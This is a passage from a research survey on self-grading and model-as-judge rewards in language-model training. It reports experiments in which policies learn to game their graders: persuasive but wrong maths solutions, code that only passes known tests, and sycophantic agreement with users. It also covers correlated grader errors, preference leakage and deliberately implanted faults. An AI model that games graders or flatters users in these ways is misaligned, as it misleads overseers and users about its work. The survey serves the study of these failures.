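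The penalty can also hit correct verdicts. Suppose an email clearly says what is broken but sets no date. The email fails as a whole, so the penalty discourages the grader's correct yes on the fault as well as any mistaken yes on the date. This may be why a lighter penalty worked better:

| Self-grading run, after 100 steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8% |
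| Penalty weight reduced to 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Replayed examples added | 76.3% |
| Eight votes instead of three | 77.0% |

All four runs used both the labelled examples and the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when either is removed. Removing replay from a three-vote run lowers the score by 0.7 points, and reducing the votes from eight to three lowers it by another 0.7. On a test with 541 prompts, each difference is about four prompts. The runs also ended at step 100, long before the step at which the unprotected run had lost 19 points, so they don't show that the safeguards keep working.

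An external grader did much better. GPT-OSS-20B, with no labelled examples to train on, raised the policy's score by 8.5 points to 82.4% in 200 steps, while the best self-grading run gained 3.1 points in 100 steps. Dash and colleagues caution against comparing their self-grading results directly with the main external-grader results, which come from 500 steps.

Separate evidence suggests that a grader needs training of its own. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions didn't make it better at checking its answers, but training it to check them improved both skills.

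### Early gains, then a collapse

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used a simpler reward. Qwen3-4B-Base solved school maths problems from GSM8K, then read each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". Because the current version of the model did the grading, the grader changed with every update.

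At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, and across six runs it stayed close to that of a model trained on the known answers. But when training continued far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising.

The policy had learned to write solutions that sounded persuasive but made no sense. They repeated the final answer or included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs $18 for free delivery. The policy gave the answer as 12 before showing any working, stated that the food came to $18, and finished with "18 − 18 + 12 = 12".

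Rentschler and Roberts attribute the collapse to solutions like these, which exploit the grader's tendency to agree. They don't show that the grader became more lenient. In shorter runs, a live grader and a frozen copy produced similar accuracy, and accuracy also declined with two frozen graders from other developers. Averaging the live grader's reward with rewards from three frozen models from other developers didn't prevent the collapse.

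Giving the grader a few correct answers did prevent it. The researchers put the correct answer in the grader's prompt for a random share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10% and slipped only slightly when it was 1%.

The reward is the logarithm of the grader's probability that a solution is correct, which may help explain why so few answers were enough. If the grader gives one persuasive wrong solution a 95% chance of being correct and another 99%, their rewards differ by only 0.04. A grader that can see the correct answer might give a wrong solution a 0.1% chance and a correct one 99%, a difference of 6.9. The researchers' version of GRPO doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so the problem with the known answer would push the policy more than 150 times as hard.

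### Separating drift from exploitation

To measure how much harm a changing grader causes, researchers have to run the same training with a grader that changes and with a frozen one. Chen and Pan (2026) did this in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* with Scale-RAE, a model that can both create images and judge whether they match a prompt. Training rewarded the model for images it judged to match. They ran two versions five times each, training the same weights in both and varying only whether the updates also reached the grader.

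Before training, the researchers collected pairs of good and bad images for the same prompts, and they had the grader rescore them at every checkpoint. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the live grader's ability to rank the images fell from 0.812 to 0.630, while the frozen grader's stayed at 0.812. This is direct evidence that the live grader drifted, even though the algorithm, like standard GRPO, never trained the grades directly. The grader became less accurate, which doesn't necessarily mean it became more lenient.

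Yet most of the damage didn't depend on drift. On GenEval, a test of whether images show what the prompt asked for, the model lost 9.4 points with the live grader and 7.6 with the frozen one. The policy had learned to produce images that the frozen grader overrated. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the frozen grader's correlation with a panel of outside image scorers also fell, from 0.76 to 0.18. Updating the grader on its own labels helped only briefly, and each of five updates helped less than the one before.

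A language model can exploit a frozen copy of itself in the same way. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the number puzzle Countdown, using a frozen copy as the grader and testing four grading prompts. With three of the prompts, the grader accepted many more wrong solutions as training went on. With the most explicit prompt, the grader remained reliable, and the policy improved about as much as one trained with a program that checked the solutions. A rising false-positive rate during training therefore doesn't prove that the grader has drifted.

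### Live graders that didn't collapse

A policy and its grader can share weights without either getting worse. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B grade its own answers to 4,000 HealthBench prompts, using the physicians' rubrics. These runs lasted about 1,250 steps and used no labelled verdicts or penalty for leniency. GPT-4.1 then scored each model's answers to 1,000 harder prompts. The original model scored 0.147, a policy trained with a frozen copy as grader scored 0.446, and two policies whose graders were updated along with them scored 0.486 and 0.500. The updated grader's agreement with physicians didn't decline.

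Several features may have protected it. The physicians' criteria are specific, so the grader has less room to lower its standard. Training reinforced only the answers and not the grader's verdicts. GRPO would also cancel out any leniency that applied equally to every answer. But the result is stronger evidence about the grading than about the answers, which grew longer and less clear. The training and test criteria come from the same benchmark, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that medical answers can satisfy more criteria while getting worse overall.

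Training the grader on 1,000 examples graded by GPT-4.1 raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.354 to 0.380 but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score. Ye and colleagues suggest that the larger model already graded well enough and that the extra task interfered.

In *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B ranked its own answers to open-ended prompts, but every batch also included outside information, in the form of answers with a known preference order to rank and problems with known solutions. Moonshot keeps correcting Kimi K2's critic in a similar way. After training, the model scored 85.15 on RewardBench, a test of graders, compared with 83.55 for a separately trained reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that URPO also showed that self-generated rewards alone often fail to produce a reliable grader. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge that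 adapts during training improved slightly on a similar test, from 92.61 to 93.95.

| Experiment | Who grades | Does the grader change? | Outside data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa and Ting, summaries | The policy | Yes | None in the reward | Reward near 0.95, quality near 0.05 |
| Dash and colleagues, no safeguards | The policy | Yes | Checklists | IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% |
| Dash and colleagues, best safeguards | The policy | Yes | Checklists, labelled verdicts | IFEval rose to 77.0% |
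| Rentschler and Roberts, long run | The policy | Yes | None | Early gains, then collapse |
| Rentschler and Roberts, known answers | The policy | Yes | Answers to 1% or 10% of problems | No collapse |
| Simonds and colleagues, Countdown | A frozen copy | No | None | Exploited with three of four prompts |
| Ye and colleagues | The policy | Yes | Physicians' rubrics | HealthBench Hard rose from 0.147 to as much as 0.500 |
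| Lu and colleagues | The policy | Yes | Ranked answers, known solutions | Better grading than a separate reward model |

A checklist alone evidently isn't enough. It tells the grader what to look for, but the grader still decides whether the answer contains it.

### Small models and short runs

The models trained in the table's experiments have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models. The results show that self-grading can fail in these ways, but not how often or how quickly it would fail at a leading AI company. Africa and Ting point out that larger models might resist inflating their grades or might inflate them more subtly. Larger models are often better graders, which would help, but when trained against a grader, they may also be better at finding its weaknesses.

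The length of a run matters as much as the size of the model. If Rentschler and Roberts had stopped when accuracy levelled off, their method would have looked as good as training on known answers. A stable run of 100 steps is therefore weak evidence about a much longer one. Chance also plays a part. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, grades became inflated in only three of five runs with the same Gemma model.

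Leading companies also mix self-graded tasks with many that a program can check, which might keep the grader accurate. It is hard to test whether this also works for open-ended tasks. Researchers noticed the collapses on IFEval and GSM8K because a program could count the wrong answers. No program can check the tone of a letter to a landlord that way, and there is no known answer to put in the grader's prompt for 1% of the letters. People's verdicts on some of the letters would be the nearest substitute.

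## Does a grader from another model family break the circle?

Instead of self-grading, a developer can use a grader from another model family, meaning a series of models that one developer builds with similar designs and data. For example, Meta's Llama could grade a Qwen policy. This avoids self-preference and a grader that changes with the policy, but not mistakes that both models share. Llama may make the same mistake about the fourteen-day law, since both models probably trained on many of the same web pages.

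### Higher grades, same accuracy

*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, by Chenyu Zhou, tests how far such mistakes carry over. Zhou first produced the mistakes through self-grading. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems from GSM8K and graded them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The model had to answer in a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low and gave the grader many wrong answers to judge.

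On 1,319 new problems, the share of answers that passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A more lenient grader can't fully explain the rise, because on a sample of 128 problems, a frozen copy of the original model accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. The new wrong answers were tidy and, on average, shorter than the old ones, but their arithmetic was wrong. When the reward came from the known answers instead, the inflation disappeared.

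The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy depends on how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $F$ the false-positive rate and $M$ the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects. The grader passes $a(1-M)$ correct answers and $(1-a)F$ wrong ones. Subtracting $a$ from the total gives

$$\text{gap}=(1-a)\,F-a\,M$$

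Before training, $F$ was 65.1% and $M$ was about 3.6%, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.51. More than two thirds of the final gap therefore existed before the model trained on any of its verdicts.

The paper lists a false-positive rate of 90.6% after training, which gives a gap of about 0.72. It reports a gap of 0.735 because that figure is the average of three runs, while the 90.6% comes from a single run. An average gap of 0.735 implies a false-positive rate of about 93%.

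Since $F$ can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-a$, so the grader can't inflate the score much when the policy is usually right. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model started at 89%, the grader was slightly too strict. But the grader still accepted 54% of the wrong answers to the maths problems in the run with reasoning, so the gap there was small because there were few wrong answers to accept. A company training a model on problems at the limit of its ability would have many more wrong answers.

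### What other graders accepted

Zhou then showed the policy's answers to models that had played no part in the training. These figures come from one run:

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Right answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
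| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, if all agree | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

The mistakes transferred almost fully to Gemma and only partly to Llama, whose false-positive rate rose by 9 points, compared with 25 for the policy's own model. But Llama also rejected more right answers after training, so in the end it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-14B, a larger grader from the policy's own family, kept more of this ability than Gemma or Llama did.

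Llama was also the grader in a separate set of training runs. The final gap averaged 0.40, compared with 0.61 for self-grading on the same number of test problems. Changing the family helped, but Llama was a stricter grader from the start, which may account for much of the difference.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with GRPO, using frozen graders from three families. The graders answered yes or no without reasoning first. The smallest policy, with half a billion parameters, began at 33% accuracy. After 150 steps, the results were:

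| Grader | Answers accepted, before → after | Policy's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 21% |

Qwen2.5-7B, the grader that stayed most reliable during training, came from the policy's own family. It was also the best of the six at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, and across all of Wang's runs, graders that were better at this ended up giving less credit to wrong answers. A developer who gives up an accurate grader to get one from another family may therefore be worse off. Even Qwen2.5-7B missed simple mistakes. It accepted 31 as the total for three people who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, when the correct total is 41.

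The mistakes also transferred less than in Zhou's experiment. Llama-3.2-3B accepted wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen grader barely more often than it accepted ordinary wrong answers. For answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen graders, Llama's false-positive rate rose by 7% to 36% of the gap between its usual rate and 100%. All these models are small, and Wang ran each combination only two to four times, but the results suggest that transfer varies widely between pairs of models.

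### Why voting doesn't solve it

In the last row of Zhou's results, the committee uses the strictest possible rule, accepting an answer only if all three model families do. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than Llama alone. Over three runs, the average was 65%.

A vote works well when graders make unrelated mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* argues that graders without the correct answer all respond to how plausible an answer looks, so they tend to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers are clumsy and each of three graders accepts 10% of them, while the other half are polished and each grader accepts 90%. Each grader then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated across all wrong answers, all three would accept 12.5% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated only within each half, all three accept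 0.1% of the clumsy answers and 72.9% of the polished ones, or 36.5% overall.

Now suppose training makes every wrong answer polished. The unanimous committee accepts 72.9% of them, and a majority vote accepts 97.2%. In general, if $s$ is the plausibility of a wrong answer and $q_i(s)$ the probability that grader $i$ accepts it, the committee's false-positive rate satisfies

$$F_{\text{committee}}=\mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\prod_i q_i(s)\Bigr]\;\ge\;\prod_i\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[q_i(s)\bigr]$$

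The right-hand side is the rate for unrelated mistakes. The inequality holds as long as no grader is less likely to accept an answer when it is more plausible. Zhou proves a similar result for any voting rule in which an extra "yes" never counts against an answer. Both results assume that the graders respond to the same signal, so they don't cover a committee in which one grader checks something else, for example by running the code.

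The committee in the experiment accepted 55% of wrong answers. It would have accepted 47% if its members had made mistakes at the same rates but independently, so most of its failure came from their high individual error rates. Overlap between graders' mistakes mattered more on programming problems. Two Qwen models and Gemma unanimously accepted 16% of a policy's wrong programs, about 2.4 times the share that independent mistakes would produce, although nobody had trained the policy against any of them.

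Using the committee as the reward made the problem worse, because the policy learned to satisfy all three members. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in this training, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

### Answering before grading

Changing the grader's prompt helped far more than changing the grader. Zhou compared two prompts for Qwen3-4B on 128 problems. With the first, the grader saw the policy's answer and had to solve the problem itself, then reject the answer if it was unsure. It accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. With the second, the grader still saw the policy's answer but had to write down its own before comparing the two, and the policy's answer passed only if they matched. Qwen3-4B then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, and Llama-3.1-8B accepted 3.5% with the same prompt.

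If the grader really works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by arriving at the same wrong answer. Its false-positive rate then can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

$$F\le 1-\text{grader's accuracy}$$

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems, so the limit is about 7%. The 71.9% rate is about ten times that, which means the policy's answer influenced the grader's solution despite the instruction to work independently.

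The method also works as a reward. In three training runs where the grader solved each maths problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented grade inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

These results come from favourable conditions. Both the grader and the policy were Qwen3-4B, but only the grader could reason, so it solved 93% of the problems and the policy about 20%. In ordinary training the policy can reason too, so the grader's own answer would often be no better than the policy's. Answering first can also do harm if the grader can't solve the task. When Zhou had graders choose the best of 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, answering first reduced Qwen3-8B's gap from 0.38 to 0.23 but raised Qwen3-1.7B's from 0.59 to 0.64.

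Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same weakness in a much stronger grader. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs in batches of eight, and the two best-scoring programs served as examples for the next batch. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests:

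| Task | Ordinary grading (two runs) | Grader answers first (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

In the interval task, the faulty programs merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. Opus found the line responsible and cited it as a reason for full marks. When Opus wrote its own program first, that program was correct and the problem disappeared. In the duration task, Opus's own program was wrong, and the search rewarded programs that shared its mistake.

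The success on intervals may have been partly luck, since Opus solved that task in only one of three separate attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved it in all three, and it let through only 4 faulty programs out of 96 when grading in the ordinary way. A developer can run this kind of check for pennies before choosing a grader. Few developers seem to use the method so far. Gozel examined 24 default grading set-ups in eight popular software packages, and none required the grader to answer first. Nine had the grader work step by step with the answer already in view.

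Graders from different companies also tend to rely on whatever solution they are given. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five leading models from five companies marked physics answers. Their average error was between about 4% and 12% of the marks, but rose to 29–60% when the researchers supplied a deliberately false solution. If a grader's own solution is wrong, a second grader that sees it may accept it.

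Answering first also works only when good answers match. Two good emails to a landlord will be worded differently, so the grader can't check one by writing its own and comparing them. It could answer a narrower question in advance, such as how long the law gives the landlord to make repairs. This would catch the false claim about a fourteen-day law if the grader answered correctly, but it wouldn't help with judging tone.

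### How independent are different models?

The more often two models make the same mistakes, the less one can correct the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this with multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

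When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, it overrated weaker models because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked them wrong whenever they correctly answered a question it had got wrong. A policy that becomes more accurate than its grader could likewise lose reward for correct answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with

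$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they agree 85% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.57. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

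All nine graders tested gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was clearly more accurate. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when compared only with models from other developers. If this continues, independent graders will become harder to find as models improve.

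Newer models from different companies still share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For $k$ graders with average correlation $\bar\phi$, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39}\approx 2.2$$

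The committee was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. An error here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and many of the questions were ambiguous, so some shared errors may be reasonable readings. But the models' combined votes were also equivalent to only about two independent votes on RewardBench, where they chose between two answers. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. These results are also a reason to be cautious about the panel of leading models that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their reference.

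Whether a grader from the same family is worse than an outsider depends on the study:

- In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The 21 grading set-ups were worth about 2.6 votes.
- *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found the reverse in its raw figures, 0.48 within families and 0.60 across them. After adjusting for ability and subject, it found no clear difference.
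- In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, and sharing a family made no clear difference.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for using a grader from another family. Lu and colleagues had models filter their own and one another's answers on nine tests, and measured how much the accuracy of the accepted answers improved. Graders from another family helped most and self-grading least, especially with models trained to reason at length. Such models already check their work while answering, so a second check by the same model adds little. The benefit of an outside grader was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike. But none of the answers came from a model trained against the outside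 grader.

A grader from another family may protect better against hidden preferences than against shared mistakes. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) made a grader favour one animal, such as elephants, and had it score lists of invented words or numbers that a policy wrote. When the grader was a version of the policy's starting model, the policy's preferences shifted slightly towards the grader's animal in 17 of 46 valid experiments, even though the policy saw no mention of that animal. They detected no such shift with graders from another family. The score was the probability the grader gave to each list, not a written verdict, so the effect may be different in ordinary grading.

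### One model as teacher and grader

Many developers pay for access to a stronger model and use it both to write example answers for the policy to imitate and to grade the policy's attempts. The policy has therefore learned from its grader's writing. The same grader may also compare the finished model with its rivals.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the final comparison. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B, the student, on each teacher's answers. Two of the teachers then each compared the answers of their two students. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the comparisons when GPT-4o grades and 40% when Gemini does. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is a fifth higher than the average. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for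 the two students.

The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The near-zero score doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were fair, because the score only detects differences between graders. It would also be zero if both overrated the same student by the same amount.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied the relationship between teacher and grader, and the way the student learned:

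| Set-up | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Teacher and grader are the same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher is a model trained on the grader's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Grader is a close relative of the teacher | 8.9% |
| Grader is an older, more distant relative from the same company | 2.8% |
| Same model, but the student learns from its preferences through DPO | 5.2% |

Using a closely related model instead of the teacher for the final comparison therefore removes only part of the bias. The DPO result is the closest to using a model purely as a grader, because the student learned which of two answers the model preferred and didn't imitate its writing. Leakage was much smaller there, but the experiment used a fixed set of pairs. In GRPO, the policy keeps adjusting to its grader over hundreds of steps, which could increase leakage.

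Much of the leakage seems to come from style. In a later test with a newer grader, rewriting the answers to remove the teacher's style roughly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on maths questions and larger on writing and programming. The graders could not reliably identify their students' answers, so asking a grader to identify the author won't reveal the problem.

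A developer with one strong model should probably use it either to write the examples or to make the final comparison, and find an unrelated model for the other job. This removes much of the advantage of familiar phrasing, but not an error that both models share. If the teacher's examples cite the fourteen-day law, the policy learns to cite it, the teacher rewards it for doing so, and a grader from another company may still give the email full marks.

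## Can self-grading entrench bad values?

Most of the mistakes discussed so far have been errors of quality, such as a wrong sum or a law that doesn't exist. A model can also have bad values, meaning that it consistently aims at the wrong thing. Suppose a tenant writes "I can stop paying rent until the heating works, can't I?", and the model says yes because it tends to agree with users, a fault researchers call sycophancy. If the same model grades that answer, it may give it high marks for being supportive. A lawyer could correct the legal claim, but the law doesn't settle how far a model should go to please its user. Kimi K2's preference for confident answers falls somewhere between an error of quality and a bad value.

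### Correcting a model with written principles

The idea of using a model's own judgments to correct its values goes back to Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that had learned from human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They then proceeded as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful output, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi.
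2. It criticises its answer against a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrites the answer. It does this four times for each prompt.
3. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The resulting model writes pairs of answers, and a feedback model picks the better one in each pair according to a randomly drawn principle.
5. A preference model learns to predict these choices and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

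The feedback model was usually a pretrained model separate from the policy, so its standard couldn't become more lenient as the policy changed. People also still judged helpfulness, and the preference model learned from 135,296 of their choices along with 182,831 harmlessness choices made by the feedback model.

Paid human raters judged the final model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the final model because the raters were told to prefer answers that explain an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had often rewarded evasion.

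The best argument for the method is that anyone can read its 16 principles, unlike tens of thousands of human labels, whose combined effect is impossible to summarise. It also means that fewer people have to spend their working days coaxing harmful text out of a model, though people still wrote 42,496 of the prompts in this project. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the method could also make it easier for developers to release a model that people have barely observed.

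The main worry is that the grading model interprets the principles it applies. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". A sycophantic model may judge that a friendly person would agree with a tenant's claim about the rent. The principle stays public and unchanged, but the standard applied in practice comes from the model's weights. Bai and colleagues say this kind of supervision could work for very capable systems only if the supervisor keeps pace with them and "remains aligned with our intended goals and constraints".

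The paper's own examples show how unreliable the critiques could be. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery shop, the model's first rewrite removed the harmful advice, but its fourth critique objected that the answer might be too intense for young children, whom the user hadn't mentioned. In the largest models, leaving out the critiques made no noticeable difference to how harmless the rewrites were. The instruction to remove harmful content seems to have caused most of the improvement, so a critique is weak evidence of why an answer changed.

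With too much training, the model also became overly harsh towards users who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reduced this by rewriting some of the principles, but they first had to notice the problem themselves by reading the answers.

### What developers say about grading with their own models

Anthropic still relies on a version of this method. In January 2026, it announced a much longer constitution, which explains the company's reasons instead of listing separate principles. Claude uses this constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers, and Anthropic can train future Claude models on that data. Claude also had some part in writing the constitution, since *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

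The announcement doesn't specify how much of the reward depends on Claude's rankings. It warns of a gap between the company's intentions and how its models behave, and mentions other checks, such as research into the models' internal workings. If an older Claude ranks the answers for a newer one, an unnoticed value in the older model could pass to the newer one. This is an inference from the method, and Anthropic hasn't reported a case.

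Moonshot's generative reward models play a similar role in training Kimi K2.5.

Developers also use their own models as graders when they test a finished model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude with GPT-5 as graders of political even-handedness. The two models seemed to weigh the grading instructions differently, with Claude putting more emphasis on whether both sides got answers similar in substance and presentation. Such a disagreement is useful because it shows that part of the result depends on the grader.

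Anthropic has also tested whether Claude models favour transcripts that they believe Claude wrote. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026), labelling a transcript as Claude's raised scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. The results for the two larger models are reassuring about the label's effect, but the test doesn't detect bad values that the grader shares with the model it grades, since a grader that approves of sycophancy in any model's answers would pass.

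Claude's role in its own assessment sometimes goes beyond grading. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the Opus 4.6 system card, points out that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to help debug the model's own evaluation. One of Anthropic's system cards has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". Another critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It adds that this shows some conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

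### Training faulty models on their own answers

To find out whether self-training preserves a bad value, researchers need a model that reliably has one. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, created such models deliberately. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, they trained seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults:

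- Sycophancy: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.
- Reward hacking: for example, the model writes code that works only for the known tests.
- Emergent misalignment: after training on risky financial advice, it gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- Spurious correlation: it rates a restaurant review as positive because the review mentions the ambiance.

Each faulty model then wrote new answers and trained on them. In the self-refinement condition, it drafted an answer, improved it and trained on the improved version. This resembles the first half of Constitutional AI, but with no principles to guide the revision. In the self-rewarding condition, it scored its answer from 0 to 5 and trained on the answer with the score written in front. Yuan and colleagues had used such scores to choose between answers, but here every answer went into the training data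 whatever its score, so the condition is a poor test of ordinary self-grading.

Africa and Mani also ran two comparisons. In one, the model trained on its own answers with no grading or revision. In the other, an outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, picked the best of several answers. The table gives the average rate of each fault at the start and the change in percentage points for models of up to 20 billion parameters:

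| Fault | Rate at the start | Self-refinement | Self-rewarding | Ungraded answers | Outside reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | +7.8 | +6.0 | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | −11.6 | −1.5 | −7.1 | −6.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | −5.3 | −1.9 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | +0.1 | −2.7 | +1.2 | +1.7 |

Self-refinement reduced two of the faults but made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a single, stable habit, whereas reward hacking takes many forms that don't reinforce one another. They found that answers from a small and a large Llama model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But the sycophancy prompts were all arithmetic problems of one kind, which may explain some of that difference.

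The rise in sycophancy is also less widespread than the averages suggest. Across the five methods in which models wrote their own training answers, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B but by only about 4 points on average across all five models. The other four therefore showed almost no increase on average, though some may have started too close to 100% to rise much. The version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta had already trained to follow instructions showed no increase (−0.2). Africa and Mani conclude that training with human feedback protects a model, which would give developers who apply self-grading after such training less reason to worry.

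It is unclear how much of the harm came from the model's judgment of its own work. Sycophancy hardly changed when models trained on ungraded answers, which suggests that revising or scoring the answers contributed. But in direct comparisons, neither self-refinement nor self-rewarding was significantly worse than ungraded training. Even when an outside grader, Skywork-Reward-V2, picked the answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was small.

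Africa and Mani also prove when choosing the highest-scoring answer makes a fault more common. Let $\eta(s)$ be the share of answers with score $s$ that have the fault, and let $S_{(k)}$ be the highest score among $k$ answers. Then

$$\Pr(\text{the chosen answer has the fault})=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(S_{(k)})\bigr]$$

If faulty answers tend to score higher, picking the top-scoring answer from a larger set makes a faulty pick more likely. Suppose half of the model's answers agree with the tenant about the rent, and the grader always scores those higher. The higher-scoring of two answers then agrees with the tenant 75% of the time, and the highest-scoring of four does so 94% of the time.

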